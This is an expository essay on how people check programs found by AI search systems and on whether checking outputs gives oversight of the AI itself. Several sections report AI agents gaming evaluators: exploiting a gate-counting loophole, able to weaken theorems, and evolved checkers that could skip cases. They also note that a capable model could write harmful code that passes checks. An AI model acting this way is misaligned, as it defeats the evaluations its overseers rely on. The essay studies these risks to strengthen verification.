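In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which uses AlphaEvolve on three mathematical problems, the mathematician is responsible for designing a score that reflects the intended mathematics. Once the checker is correct, the code that generates proposals can use any method. Getting the checker right often means handling rounding errors and conditions that a computer can test only at sample points.

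Exact arithmetic removes rounding errors but takes longer. For one problem, the score depended on the last place where a function changes sign. Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast evaluator that rounded its numbers, which they called "leaky", with a slower one that used exact fractions. For a related problem about packing spheres, they had to use extended precision and exact fractions.

Exactness can also restrict the search. To count how often points lie exactly on lines, the team allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This made the count reliable but excluded arrangements that can't exist on such a grid.

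An easier remedy is to forbid the inputs that cause trouble. One problem asks for seven infinitely long cylinders of equal width that all touch one another. Nearly parallel cylinders may come closest to each other very far away, where rounding errors can be large, so the evaluator required every contact to fall inside a fixed cube. In a problem about polygons, the evaluator divided each error by the square of the shortest side, so that AlphaEvolve couldn't reduce the error just by pushing corners together. Both safeguards require someone to anticipate the loophole.

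The strongest results come with a proof that any remaining numerical error does not invalidate them. For the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve fitted 593 spheres around a central sphere, beating the previous record by one. The computed positions had tiny overlaps, but a mathematical result shows that an exact arrangement exists whenever the overlaps are small enough. For the problem of spreading points evenly over a sphere, the evaluator accepted any arrangement with an error below 10⁻⁸. Several of these arrangements would improve on published bounds, but the team left it to future work to prove that exact solutions exist nearby.

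The three-dimensional *moving sofa* problem shows how rigorous checking can lower a score. The aim is to find the largest object that can pass through a corridor with two turns in different planes. Standard geometry software accumulated errors that were hard to control and often failed after thousands of steps. The team instead divided the object into small cells, moved it in very small steps and counted only the cells that provably stayed inside the corridor. They estimate the volume of AlphaEvolve's best object at 1.84 but can guarantee only 1.81, which is still higher than their estimate of 1.77 for the better of two earlier designs.

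Staged checks use a fast evaluator during the search and a stricter one afterwards. For a problem about the size of a polynomial around a circle, the evaluator sampled a limited number of points during the search, and the team later checked the results on a finer set. The later check catches a program that exploits the spacing of the samples, but only after the search has spent time on it. It doesn't help if both stages contain the same mistake. In the triangle problem, for example, plotting more points would not have fixed the error if the team had still joined them with straight lines.

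### Test coverage

Even a flawless evaluator tests only the inputs it is given. AlphaDev's VarInt routine decodes integers in Protocol Buffers, Google's format for storing and sending structured data. The format uses fewer bytes for smaller numbers. Each byte holds seven bits of the number and one bit that marks whether another byte follows. For example, 300 becomes the bytes 172 and 2. Subtracting the marker, worth 128, from the first byte leaves 44, and 44 + 2 × 128 = 300.

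AlphaDev received a reward for each of the 80 test inputs that its program decoded correctly. The winning program has no branches, and it saves time partly by combining two operations into one instruction. The table compares the tests for this program with those for other discovered programs.

| Program | Inputs scored during the search | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| sort3 | 13 orderings | 13 orderings |
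| sort5 | 541 orderings | 541 orderings |
| VarInt | 80 encoded numbers | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, for 64-bit numbers |
| c12 | 20 sequences of 120 items | about 10²²⁹ |
| c14 | 5 sequences of 5,000 items | about 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ |

The number of tests matters less than whether an argument shows that the results extend to untested inputs. Thirteen tests are enough to verify sort3 because its behavior depends only on the order of its inputs. A decoder works on the bits of a number, so it could handle 80 common values correctly and still fail on a rare one. A proof could show that the decoder is also correct on the values that weren't tested.

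If a fault affects a share *p* of inputs, the chance that *N* random tests all miss it is

$$(1-p)^N$$

A fault that affects 1% of inputs has a 95% chance of being missed by five random tests, 82% by 20 and 45% by 80. The VarInt test inputs weren't random, and covering common uses makes a common failure less likely. But someone who deliberately sends unusual data is looking for the cases that such a test set leaves out.

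Mankowitz and colleagues suggest that AlphaDev could also work on hash functions, which turn data into short codes. The score would be the number of collisions, or cases where two inputs get the same code. A hash function with few collisions on the test data might have many on other data, and there is no list of correct outputs to check it against.

### Good scores on the wrong inputs

One problem given to AlphaEvolve, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, is to find the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover an *n* × *n* grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and column. When *n* is a perfect square, the answer is *n* + 2√*n* − 3, so a 36 × 36 grid needs 45 tiles. The prompt specified a program that worked for every *n*, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares, but one gave inconsistent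 results when Georgiev and colleagues ran it on other sizes.

Testing only moderately large inputs can also mislead. For a problem about sets of numbers with few different sums and products, AlphaEvolve's scores seemed to beat a known growth rate when the evaluator used primes of around a billion. But analysing the program showed that it was probably using a construction similar to a known one, whose apparent advantage would become negligible for much larger primes.

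More varied tests can help if people look at the individual results. One problem was to arrange thin triangles so that they overlap as much as possible. AlphaEvolve adapted a construction designed for powers of 2 to work with any number of triangles. A graph of the results showed sudden jumps near the powers of 2. When the number of triangles was one more than a power of 2, the program placed the extra one far from the rest. The team asked AlphaEvolve to correct this, and the jumps became smaller.

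Georgiev and colleagues also found that showing AlphaEvolve less data could improve generalisation. When they wanted a program that worked for many sizes, they showed AlphaEvolve the best previous solutions only for small sizes. They suggest that this encourages more fundamental ideas.

### Bin packing on unfamiliar data

FunSearch tested its heuristics on held-out sequences, which the search had not used, and X-evolve does the same. This can reveal a heuristic that has merely adapted to its training sequences, but not one that depends on their mix of item sizes.

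In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) ran a much broader test, using 6,064 sequences from 12 datasets to evaluate five heuristics that language models had helped to evolve and five designed by people. For each dataset, they calculated how far the number of bins exceeded the total item size divided by the bin capacity.

Best fit came first overall and was the best or joint best on ten of the 12 datasets. The evolved heuristics varied widely:

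- c12, FunSearch's heuristic for item sizes from 20 to 100, came second overall but wasn't the sole winner on any dataset.
- Another FunSearch heuristic, evolved on the same data as c12, won one dataset outright but came eighth overall.
- c14, FunSearch's heuristic for the Weibull distribution, was the worst of the ten on every dataset. It matched the best result on just one of the 6,064 sequences.

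The good result for c12 may have little to do with what FunSearch discovered. The thresholds in c12 are gaps of 7 and 21, whatever the bin's capacity, and many of the new datasets have bins with a capacity of 1,000 or more. Nearly every gap in such a bin is larger than 21, so c12 behaves much like first fit unless an item fits almost perfectly. First fit works reasonably well on most data.

Sequence length may explain part of c14's failure. FunSearch evolved it on sequences of 5,000 items, but most of the new datasets have sequences of about 1,000 or fewer. Herrmann and Pallez found that even c12 loses to best fit on short sequences of its own kind of data. But length can't be the whole explanation, because c14 also came last on a dataset with a million items per sequence, a bin capacity of 100 and item sizes drawn from Weibull distributions. This is hard to predict from reading c14's opaque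 code.

Even the ranking of evolved heuristics can change with the test data. "Evolution of Heuristics" found that its main heuristic always beat a version evolved without written descriptions. On the million-item Weibull data, Sim and colleagues found that the version without descriptions beat the main heuristic and all the others.

Sim and colleagues made most of their online datasets by shuffling the items in offline packing datasets. Their results show that someone who switched to c14 after seeing it beat best fit on its original task could end up using far more bins on a different mix of items, but not that c14 is bad at the original task.

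Google DeepMind's test of the Borg scheduling rule on later workloads was more relevant to the rule's intended use, but those results also become less informative if the jobs change substantially.

### Looking for the worst case

Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, tried to build difficult inputs into the search. They worked on a Microsoft heuristic for routing network traffic. To save time, it sends every small demand along its shortest path and then finds the best routes for the large ones.

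A heuristic can have an excellent average score and still handle some inputs badly, if those inputs are rare. Suppose a heuristic routes small demands first, along their shortest paths. Five small demands of 1 unit each have a 10-unit link on their shortest path but could go another way, while a large demand of 10 units can use only that link. The small demands leave room for only half of the large one, so the network carries 10 units in total. Rerouting the small demands would allow it to carry all 15.

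Karimi and colleagues used an analysis tool to find inputs on which the heuristic did especially badly compared with the best possible routing. Adding these *adversarial inputs* to FunSearch's evaluator was enough to produce heuristics with better worst-case results. They then used a language model to turn explanations of the failures into suggestions, and evolved separate heuristics for different kinds of input. One of these heuristics reversed the original order and routed the large demands first.

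The complete system, Robusta, produced heuristics whose worst-case performance was about 28 times better than FunSearch's on adversarial inputs that the search had not used. The heuristics also performed better on average and ran no more slowly. On a 196-node network, the worst shortfall from the best possible routing was 46% for Microsoft's heuristic and 27% for one that Robusta had evolved on a smaller network.

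These are early results from one routing problem. The method needs a mathematical model of each heuristic it tests, and the language models the team tried couldn't write these reliably enough. The team therefore generated adversarial inputs only for the original heuristic and reused them throughout the search. Those inputs may miss any new weaknesses in the heuristics the search produces.

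## Can a machine-checked proof do what reading cannot?

Herrmann and Pallez couldn't work out from the code what FunSearch's heuristic c14 does, so they had to run it. But it is easy to prove that c14 never overfills a bin, because the fixed outer program offers it only bins with enough room. Proving a property of a program requires an exact statement of the property, but not an understanding of the whole program.

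There are four main ways to check a discovered program or its output.

| Check | Example | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Sample tests | AlphaDev's VarInt decoder, on 80 inputs | The program is right on those inputs |
| Exhaustive tests | sort3, on all 13 orderings | The program is right on every input |
| Certificate check | AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme | This output is right, whatever produced it |
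| Formal verification | A quantum program that simulates fusion fuel | The program meets its specification on every allowed input |

A *certificate* is an output that anyone can check directly, such as a cap set or a multiplication scheme. Checking it proves nothing about the program that found it, but that doesn't matter if people want only the output. Formal verification is for programs that people will run on more inputs than anyone could test.

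### Checking a multiplication scheme by hand

Strassen's method multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with these seven products:

- M₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- M₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂) b₁₁
- M₃ = a₁₁ (b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- M₄ = a₂₂ (b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- M₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂) b₂₂
- M₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
- M₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

The top-left entry of the answer should be a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. Strassen computes it as M₁ + M₄ − M₅ + M₇. Multiplying out the brackets gives the following terms.

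| Term | M₁ | M₄ | −M₅ | M₇ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁₁b₁₁ | 1 | | | | 1 |
| a₁₁b₂₂ | 1 | | −1 | | 0 |
| a₂₂b₁₁ | 1 | −1 | | | 0 |
| a₂₂b₂₂ | 1 | | | −1 | 0 |
| a₂₂b₂₁ | | 1 | | −1 | 0 |
| a₁₂b₂₂ | | | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| a₁₂b₂₁ | | | | 1 | 1 |

Only the two correct terms remain. The other three entries of the answer work the same way. The calculation uses no particular values, so it holds for all matrices.

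A 4 × 4 scheme has 4,096 totals to check, one for each equation in the tensor form given earlier, and a short program can check them all. Here `T` is the table of required totals, and `U`, `V` and `W` hold the weights for the 48 multiplications.

```python
def correct(T, U, V, W):
    return all(
        T[i][j][k] == sum(u[i] * v[j] * w[k]
                          for u, v, w in zip(U, V, W))
        for i in range(16)
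        for j in range(16)
        for k in range(16))
```

This check adds up about 200,000 small products, which a laptop can do in a moment. AlphaEvolve's weights are built from whole and half numbers, which a computer stores exactly, so rounding can't hide an error. Someone who distrusts Google, Gemini and the evolved search program can write a similar checker and find out for themselves whether the algorithm is correct.

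The check proves that 48 multiplications are enough, but exhibiting a scheme cannot prove that 47 are too few. Similarly, the certificate for the 512-point cap set shows that a set of that size exists, but not that it is the largest.

### Evolving the checker as well

Some certificates take much longer to check. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, used AlphaEvolve to help prove that certain problems are hard to solve even approximately. One of them, MAX-4-CUT, is to divide the points of a graph into four groups so that as many lines as possible run between different groups. They proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 98.7% of the maximum number of such lines, down from the previous figure of 98.83%. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for a large class of other difficult problems.

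The proof relies on a *gadget*, a small graph that translates one equation from a problem known to be hard into part of a MAX-4-CUT problem. AlphaEvolve searched for gadgets, and people wrote the argument that turns any suitable gadget into a theorem about graphs of every size.

The winning MAX-4-CUT gadget has 19 variables with four possible values each, which gives about 275 billion combinations to check. Checking that many for every candidate would take too long, so the team also used AlphaEvolve to speed up the checking code. It scored each version by how many variables it could handle in an average of one second. The final version was 10,000 times as fast as the original, partly because it ruled out many combinations without trying them.

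This arrangement leaves room for evaluator exploitation, because a checker can run even faster by skipping combinations it should check. As safeguards, Nagda and colleagues tested each version on graphs from 20 kinds of random model and had a separate language model judge whether the code was correct. Either safeguard alone let wrong checkers through, but together they were enough, as far as the team could tell by inspecting the code. The original checker was too slow to produce reference answers for the largest test graphs, so the team took them from earlier evolved checkers. A mistake in one version could therefore have carried over to the next.

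The theorems don't depend on any evolved checker, because the team checked the final gadgets with a brute-force program that tries every combination. That program is slow, but the team needed it only for those gadgets. A faulty evolved checker could have wasted search time or hidden a better gadget, but it could not have made a theorem false.

The same paper improved a result on the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a set of places. Guaranteeing a tour less than 1/110, or about 0.9%, longer than the shortest is now known to be NP-hard, where the previous figure was 1/116. The gadget here has only 12 points, and the team could hand-write a checker that ran in about a second.

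### From tested sizes to every size

A certificate check covers one object. If a program builds an object for every size, testing it on some sizes leaves the rest uncertain, as with the tiling programs that worked only for perfect squares.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* gives an example of how to close this gap. AlphaEvolve found a general construction, written as a program, for the finite field Kakeya problem, which asks for the smallest set of grid points that contains a line in every direction. Google DeepMind's Deep Think then proved that the program is correct and found a formula for the size of the sets it produces. Another of the company's systems, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Wieser (2025) brought the example to the attention of Lean users.

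### Quantum programs that nobody can test

Quantum computers store information in *qubits*, and an ordinary computer may need 2ⁿ numbers to describe *n* of them. Nobody can simulate a general program for thousands of qubits, and no existing quantum computer is large enough to run one reliably. An evaluator that has to run programs is therefore useless for much of quantum computing.

Automated checking can work for some quantum circuits. In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026) focused on circuits that evaluate ordinary functions, such as arithmetic. Language models proposed the circuits, and an independent evaluator checked and scored them. On seven of eight tasks, the new circuits needed fewer qubits and fewer of a resource-intensive type of gate than the best published ones. According to Anthropic's *Designing more efficient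 quantum circuits with Claude* (2026), the model received each task in plain language, along with the automated evaluator.

Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, required a proof instead. For each task, researchers at Google wrote a specification in Lean with some parts missing. Teams of Gemini 4 agents had to fill in:

- the number of extra qubits the program uses as workspace
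- the program itself
- its cost
- a proof that the program is correct
- a proof that its cost is no higher than claimed

The proofs use *Hoare logic*, which connects a condition that holds before a program runs to one that must hold afterwards. The reasoning starts from the final condition and works backwards. Suppose a program adds 1 to *x* and then doubles the result, and *x* must end as 10. Then *x* must be 5 before the doubling and 4 before the addition. A quantum state can partially satisfy a condition, so the quantum version uses a number between 0 and 1 instead of true or false. A proof shows that the final state satisfies the final condition at least as well as the initial state satisfied the initial condition.

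The specification for the fusion task sets requirements that no set of tests could fully check. Fusion fuel keeps burning only if the fast alpha particles it produces give enough energy back to it. To calculate how quickly they do so, the program must simulate one alpha particle and 218 electrons moving among 216 fixed protons. Its error must stay within 0.01 for every physically allowed state of the electrons and every arrangement of the protons, over ten different lengths of time. The program must also return its workspace qubits to their starting state.

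Agents could cheat by weakening a theorem, changing a definition or adding an assumption. A separate verifier therefore rechecks every submission in a clean environment. It confirms that the theorems and all the definitions behind them match the original specification, that the proof has no gaps or extra assumptions, and that the proved amount of computation matches the claim.

This check let teams reuse each other's programs without reviewing the code. They shared verified programs on a wiki and met every four hours to discuss unproved ideas. The largest single saving in a photochemistry task was 34%. One team suggested the idea at a meeting, and another refined and proved it.

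### How much the new programs save

Shirobokov and colleagues measure resource use by multiplying the number of qubits by the number of T gates, a resource-intensive operation on error-corrected quantum computers.

| Task | Qubits, before and after | T gates, before and after | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine | 245 → 100 | 440,576 → 3,698 | 290 times |
| Fusion fuel | 5,650 → 4,338 | 959 billion → 106 billion | 11.8 times |
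| Photochemistry | 6,198 → 6,033 | 804 billion → 100 billion | 8.2 times |
| Drug-metabolising enzyme | 481 → 333 | 2.26 billion → 1.31 billion | 2.5 times |

In a fifth task, searching a list with several queries at once, the new programs cut the expected number of rounds by a factor of up to 2.57.

Most of the fusion saving comes from a shortcut that looks like a bug. The agents' program moves the electrons onto a grid in ordinary space, where the Pauli exclusion principle allows at most two electrons at any point. For a point with *n* electrons, part of the calculation requires 1 − *n*, but the program computes cos(π*n*/2).

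| Electrons at the point | 1 − *n* | cos(π*n*/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 |

The values differ for three electrons, which a careful reader might well report as an error. The Lean proof shows that the difference is harmless, because no state in the specification has three electrons at one point. The cosine's absolute value also never exceeds 1, however many electrons there are, so the program can take larger steps. It needs 12.8 times fewer steps, although each uses 1.42 times as many T gates.

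The much larger cost reduction for arcsine depended less on formal proof. An ordinary computer can test some quantum circuits for arcsine in seconds, and the agents searched those first. That search alone reduced the cost by a factor of about 217. The agents then switched to Lean and improved the circuit further, at first with the same kinds of gate. Only the last 11% reduction needed gates that the fast tests couldn't handle.

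### What the proofs cover

For each program, Lean has checked that the error stays within the specified limit and that the program uses no more qubits and T gates than stated. The "after" figures in the table therefore have proofs.

The machine-checked proof doesn't cover the "before" figures. Shirobokov and colleagues calculated them from published designs, so the factors of 290 and 11.8 are only as reliable as those comparisons. They note that a recent circuit for one part of the arcsine baseline, a 2018 design, could reduce the baseline's gate count by up to a factor of three, which would lower the improvement to a factor of roughly 100. But the comparison also favors the old design, because it is less accurate than the new one and their count leaves out some of its gates.

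The cost formula is also a modelling choice. A machine that could run many T gates at the same time, or store idle qubits with little overhead, would need a different formula. The choice affects how large the savings are more than whether they exist, because all four programs in the table use both fewer qubits and fewer T gates than their baselines.

Lean also does not establish that the simplified physical model matches real fusion fuel. The fusion specification leaves out the resources needed to prepare the initial state and read the result, which the team considers negligible. The program is far from usable because one run needs about 100 billion T gates and the full calculation needs 500 runs, while researchers expect early error-corrected machines to manage about a million operations.

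Nobody has written out the photochemistry program in full, so an auditor could not yet get a complete list of its gates. The program contains more than three million rotations whose exact settings no one has computed. The Lean proof shows that suitable settings exist and puts an upper limit on the number of T gates they need. A known method could compute the settings in a reasonable time. The older design also has rotations whose settings haven't been computed.

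### When the specification is wrong

A program can be proved to meet its specification and still not do the intended task. The enzyme task is to estimate the energies of a molecule's low-lying states. If the specification had covered only the lowest state, a program with no gates could have passed by always returning a fixed number close to the right answer. This would be the formal equivalent of the empty sorting program that gets a good score.

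Shirobokov and colleagues avoided this by requiring the same program to work for every state within 100 units of the lowest, with a typical error of at most 1 unit. No fixed answer can be within 1 unit of both ends of that range.

The researchers and teams revised the specifications to close loopholes they hadn't foreseen. In one case, agents exploited how a specification counted a certain gate, which improved the official score without improving the circuit.

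*Lean-QuantumAlg* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler way for a proof to fail to establish what it was meant to. Three quantum gates called CNOTs can swap two qubits. An agent might prove that a circuit performs the swap and then, for the gate count, prove separately that 3 = 1 + 1 + 1. Lean would accept both proofs, but the second proves nothing about the circuit. In larger programs, a specification might count a routine that uses many gates as a single gate, or omit the number of times a program has to run.

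Zhang and colleagues' framework ties the correctness proof and the resource count to the same run of the program, so a person has to read only the problem statement and the list of permitted operations. In tests on nine quantum algorithms, these made up less than 1% of the code each time. For an attack on the RSA-2048 encryption standard, they came to roughly 830 of 193,000 lines. A reader who doesn't yet trust the framework's shared definitions has about 4,400 lines to read. Zhang and colleagues point out that these figures measure the amount of code, not how hard it is to understand.

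Formal verification still requires reading, but people read a specification instead of a long program that perhaps nobody understands. The specification is shorter, and people wrote it to be understood. A specialist still has to read it, because someone who knows Lean but no physics could easily miss a mistake in the equations for the electrons.

A specification can also be too strict. To match the published design, the photochemistry program had to be correct even for electron states that can't occur in nature. This requirement ruled out the kind of shortcut that saved so much in the fusion program.

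### Goals without a specification

Some programs have an obvious specification. A VarInt decoder, for example, must recover the number the encoder stored. When a search rewrites an existing program or circuit, the specification can be that the new version behaves like the old one, as with AlphaEvolve's change to the TPU circuit.

Good scheduling has no such definition. One can prove that AlphaEvolve's Borg rule never prefers a very unbalanced match to a balanced one, but one can't prove how much capacity it will recover, because that depends on the jobs that arrive. A mathematician might prove that c12 beats best fit on average for one distribution of item sizes, but a company would still need data to know whether its own parcels follow that distribution. Proof can rule out certain disasters in these programs, but their performance still has to be tested and monitored.

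### Certain but unread

A proof can also settle a question without anyone having read it. In one case, reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's AI, Claude, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof, 17 million lines of Lean, on 20 November 2026, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes computer checks that also confirmed a 76,000-line version posted on 25 November.

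At one line a second, the first version would take 197 days to read without a break, and the second 21 hours. The hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Lean. People must read those lines to know what the computer has confirmed, but they have to study the proof to learn why the hypothesis is true.

The arcsine circuit is small enough that, after the agents had proved it correct, Shirobokov and colleagues could work out how it operates. It divides the numbers from 0 to 1 into 440 intervals, which get narrower towards 1, where arcsine rises steeply. On each interval, it looks up the coefficients of a quadratic polynomial and adds the polynomial's value to the input. The proof was enough for them to trust the circuit, but it covers only arcsine, so an engineer who wanted to adapt the circuit to another function would need this explanation.

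## Does checking the program give people oversight of the AI that wrote it?

The arcsine circuit comes with a proof, so an engineer can use it without trusting the Gemini agents that designed it. The proof gives people control over the circuit, but the same agents can still write other programs, with or without proofs. AI safety researchers disagree about how far control over an AI's outputs can replace control over the AI itself. Discovered programs are small enough for researchers to test both positions on real code.

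### Why a finished program is easier to control than an agent

Google could in principle have let a language model act as its scheduler and choose a machine for each job. A system that takes actions itself, instead of producing something for people to use, is called an *agent*. To oversee it, people would have to watch its decisions as it made them, and good decisions one week would not guarantee good decisions the next.

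The function that AlphaEvolve wrote for Borg stays the same until somebody edits it, so an engineer investigating a strange choice can enter the same numbers and get the same scores. It receives only four numbers and returns only a score, and nothing in its few lines opens a file or a network connection. Google could also read, simulate and reject the function before it affected a real data centre, which isn't possible with an action that an agent has already taken.

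Some of this safety comes from the code around the function. Borg applies the rule only to machines that have room for the job, and FunSearch ran its candidates in a sandbox. A ten-line Python function could delete files if someone ran it without such limits, so an auditor has to check the surrounding code too.

### Turning what networks learn into proved code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want this to be the rule for all powerful AI. Networks would discover algorithms and knowledge, and AI would then rewrite these as *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. Computers, drones and DNA-synthesis machines would run only code with a valid proof. People would generally not deploy the networks themselves, because their inner workings look too messy to verify.

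The plan has four steps: discovering the algorithm, specifying what the code must do, writing the code, and proving that it meets the specification. People would keep control of the specification, with AI helping them find omissions, and AI could do the other three steps. But AI would not be allowed to write the program that checks the proofs. This checker can be short enough for people to inspect, even when the proofs are far too long to read. One for the proof language Metamath has about 300 lines of Python.

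Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to handle this by splitting large proofs into parts. For example, if a proof is a string of 40 ones and zeros, there are about 1.1 trillion candidates, but if it splits into two independent halves of 20, there are only about 2.1 million in total.

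The plan also assumes that ordinary code can do what a trained network does. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that networks succeed because they learn well, and that they have no special advantage after training. A small change to a network's weights makes a small change to its output, so training can improve it gradually. A Python program can't be adjusted this gradually, so it is hard to search for a good one directly. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that once a network has found a good algorithm, conventional code could run it just as efficiently.

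*Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* bases part of its argument on the fact that a computer has a finite number of states. If none of those states breaks a safety rule, a proof exists, because one could in principle list them all. So if there is no proof, some state must break the rule, and a hostile superintelligence might find it. In practice, though, people know only that nobody has found a proof, not that none exists. A complete list for the 64-bit VarInt decoder would be impossibly long, and a safe program could fail to get approval because nobody had found a shorter proof.

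Two years later, Tegmark (2025) reported in *Provably Safe AI* that when people supplied the specification, AI could write both the code and the proof for 82% of tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. When AI only had to write the proof for existing code, its success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. AI has since produced Lean proofs millions of lines long, so writing proofs is unlikely to remain the main obstacle.

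Getting the knowledge out of a network may be harder. Tegmark compares it to asking an expert who has invented a way to fly a rocket to write the method down as code instead of flying it. He conjectures that smarter networks will be able to write down a larger share of what they know. The 2023 paper notes, however, that this ability could come too late, because a system may need human-level general intelligence to explain itself well enough. The alternative is for another AI to extract the algorithm from the network's weights.

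FunSearch and AlphaEvolve avoid this step because their networks write programs directly. But that limits them to tasks that a program can do and an evaluator can score. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves give translation, image generation and conversation as examples where networks outperform any code that people know how to write. Nobody has an exact specification of a good translation, so even if someone extracted the code from a translation network, it is unclear what they could prove about it.

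### What a good program leaves unknown about the model

A correct program is weak evidence about the system that wrote it. AlphaDev found a 17-instruction sort3, and so did an older method that makes random edits to a working program. Nobody could tell from the instructions which of the two wrote them, let alone whether that system was trustworthy.

The auditor also sees a very unusual sample, because people usually look only at the few highest-scoring programs from a run. Those programs are poor evidence of what the language model typically writes.

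The discarded programs and the logs can be more informative. For example, the prompt injections in the three-guards puzzle were obvious to anyone who read the programs. So a bad program can reveal a problem with the search, but the search may still have a problem when the program is good. A sufficiently capable model could also deliberately write harmful code that passes the checks.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people don't need to trust an AI if they check everything it produces, since a valid proof is valid whatever the AI's intentions. The argument fails if any output goes unchecked. The same Gemini models that write scheduling rules for AlphaEvolve also answer questions and give advice, and a proof about a scheduling rule doesn't verify those other outputs.

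### Outputs that people may be unable to check

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human checking fails exactly where it would matter most. His *AGI Ruin* (2022), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, and several of them concern checking.

An AI that is better than people in some field will consider options they would not think of. The effects of its outputs also depend on the real world, which people only partly understand. If an output lets people do something they could not do before, it probably relies on facts they don't know, so they can't foresee all its consequences by inspecting it. If they could, the AI would be much weaker than they are in that field. Yudkowsky concludes that no output is both powerful enough to save the world and safe to use once people have checked it.

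The essay's example is an air conditioner in the thirteenth century. People of that time could not have seen why the air comes out cold, even with the complete design, because the machine relies on physics they didn't know.

Discovered programs show that people can sometimes check what they could neither produce nor explain. Nobody has fully explained why the 512-point cap set is so large, but a short program can confirm that it is valid. Yudkowsky could accept this, because his argument is about consequences in a world that people only partly understand. His essay allows that a superintelligence might not be able to beat a person at tic-tac-toe, and although cap sets are much harder, people know their rules just as completely.

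Tegmark and Omohundro hope to extend proof to the physical world by modelling devices mathematically. Such a proof covers only the physics in the model, and a thirteenth-century model of the air conditioner would have left out the physics that makes it cool the air. One open problem they list is how to limit the errors that come from treating a physical system as a computation.

### Is checking easier than producing?

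In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that there is a good chance powerful AI will permanently disempower humanity, but rejects this pessimism about checking, arguing that in most research and engineering, work is much easier to check than to produce.

Many everyday tasks are much easier to check than to do. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* mentions sudoku puzzles, which take a long time to solve but almost none to check. Another example is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, although anyone can quickly see whether it works.

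John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, is much less convinced. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he identifies the ease of checking as the main difference between his expectations about AI and Christiano's.

The website example shows why one might have doubts, since a visitor can quickly see that photos load and messages arrive, but not that the site is secure. Sudoku belongs to a class of problems whose answers are all easy to check, and many problems are outside that class. For example, writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no method can tell for every program whether it will stop. The writer of a program can stick to simple techniques they know are safe, while the checker has to deal with whatever the writer chose, on every possible input. Formal verification helps only if somebody can write down what the program should do, which may be as much work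 as writing the program.

One reply is that a reviewer doesn't have to be able to judge every program, because they can reject one that is too hard to follow and ask for a simpler one. This would have worked well with c14, since the simple rule with two thresholds uses fewer bins than c14 does. It works less well when the obscure program is the only good one available, because the reviewer then has to give up the benefit or accept the risk.

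People can also get help finding faults. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says that people would find it very hard to evaluate a whole codebase written by a language model, because they are not good at finding subtle bugs. But if a second model points out possible bugs, people can judge much more easily whether each one is real.

For example, a reader of Neri's 15-instruction sorting program may never think to test it on a mix of negative and non-negative numbers, but once somebody suggests it, anyone can run the program and see that the output is wrong. A reported bug is therefore easy to confirm. If the second model reports nothing, though, the code may be correct, or the second model may have missed the same bug as the first.

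The difficulty of checking therefore depends on the task. *Can we safely automate alignment research* likewise argues that some kinds of AI safety research are easier to evaluate than others, and it expresses particular optimism about handing the easier-to-evaluate kinds over to AI.

### The arguments applied to three programs

| | sort3 | c14 | Borg rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people can prove | It sorts every input | It never overfills a bin | It never ranks a very unbalanced machine above a balanced one |
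| What they have to measure | Its speed | How many bins it uses | How much capacity it recovers |
| What a bad version would do | Corrupt data in other programs | Waste bins | Waste computing capacity |

A faulty sort3 could do the most damage of the three because so much other software depends on it, but it is also the easiest to check. Christiano is clearly right here. The specification fits in one sentence, there are 13 inputs to test, and nothing in the outside world affects whether the output is in order. Its speed does depend on things outside the routine, so LLVM's reviewers had to consider slow comparators.

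The evidence from c14 is closer to what Wentworth would expect. FunSearch produced the heuristic automatically, but experts could describe it only approximately, even after several rounds of experiments. A warehouse manager, however, may have a narrower question, such as whether c14 would have used fewer bins than best fit for last month's parcels. Running both heuristics on that month's records would answer this quickly. The answer may not hold next month, as the tests on unfamiliar data showed, so the manager would have to keep checking.

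Nobody could have calculated the Borg rule's savings from its formula, so the engineers had to rely on simulations and measurements. This is a small version of the problem Yudkowsky describes, because the rule's consequences depended on a system too complicated to work out on paper. Trial and error was acceptable because a bad rule would only have wasted capacity until somebody replaced it. Yudkowsky is worried about outputs that could kill everyone, where people would have no chance to learn from the first failure.

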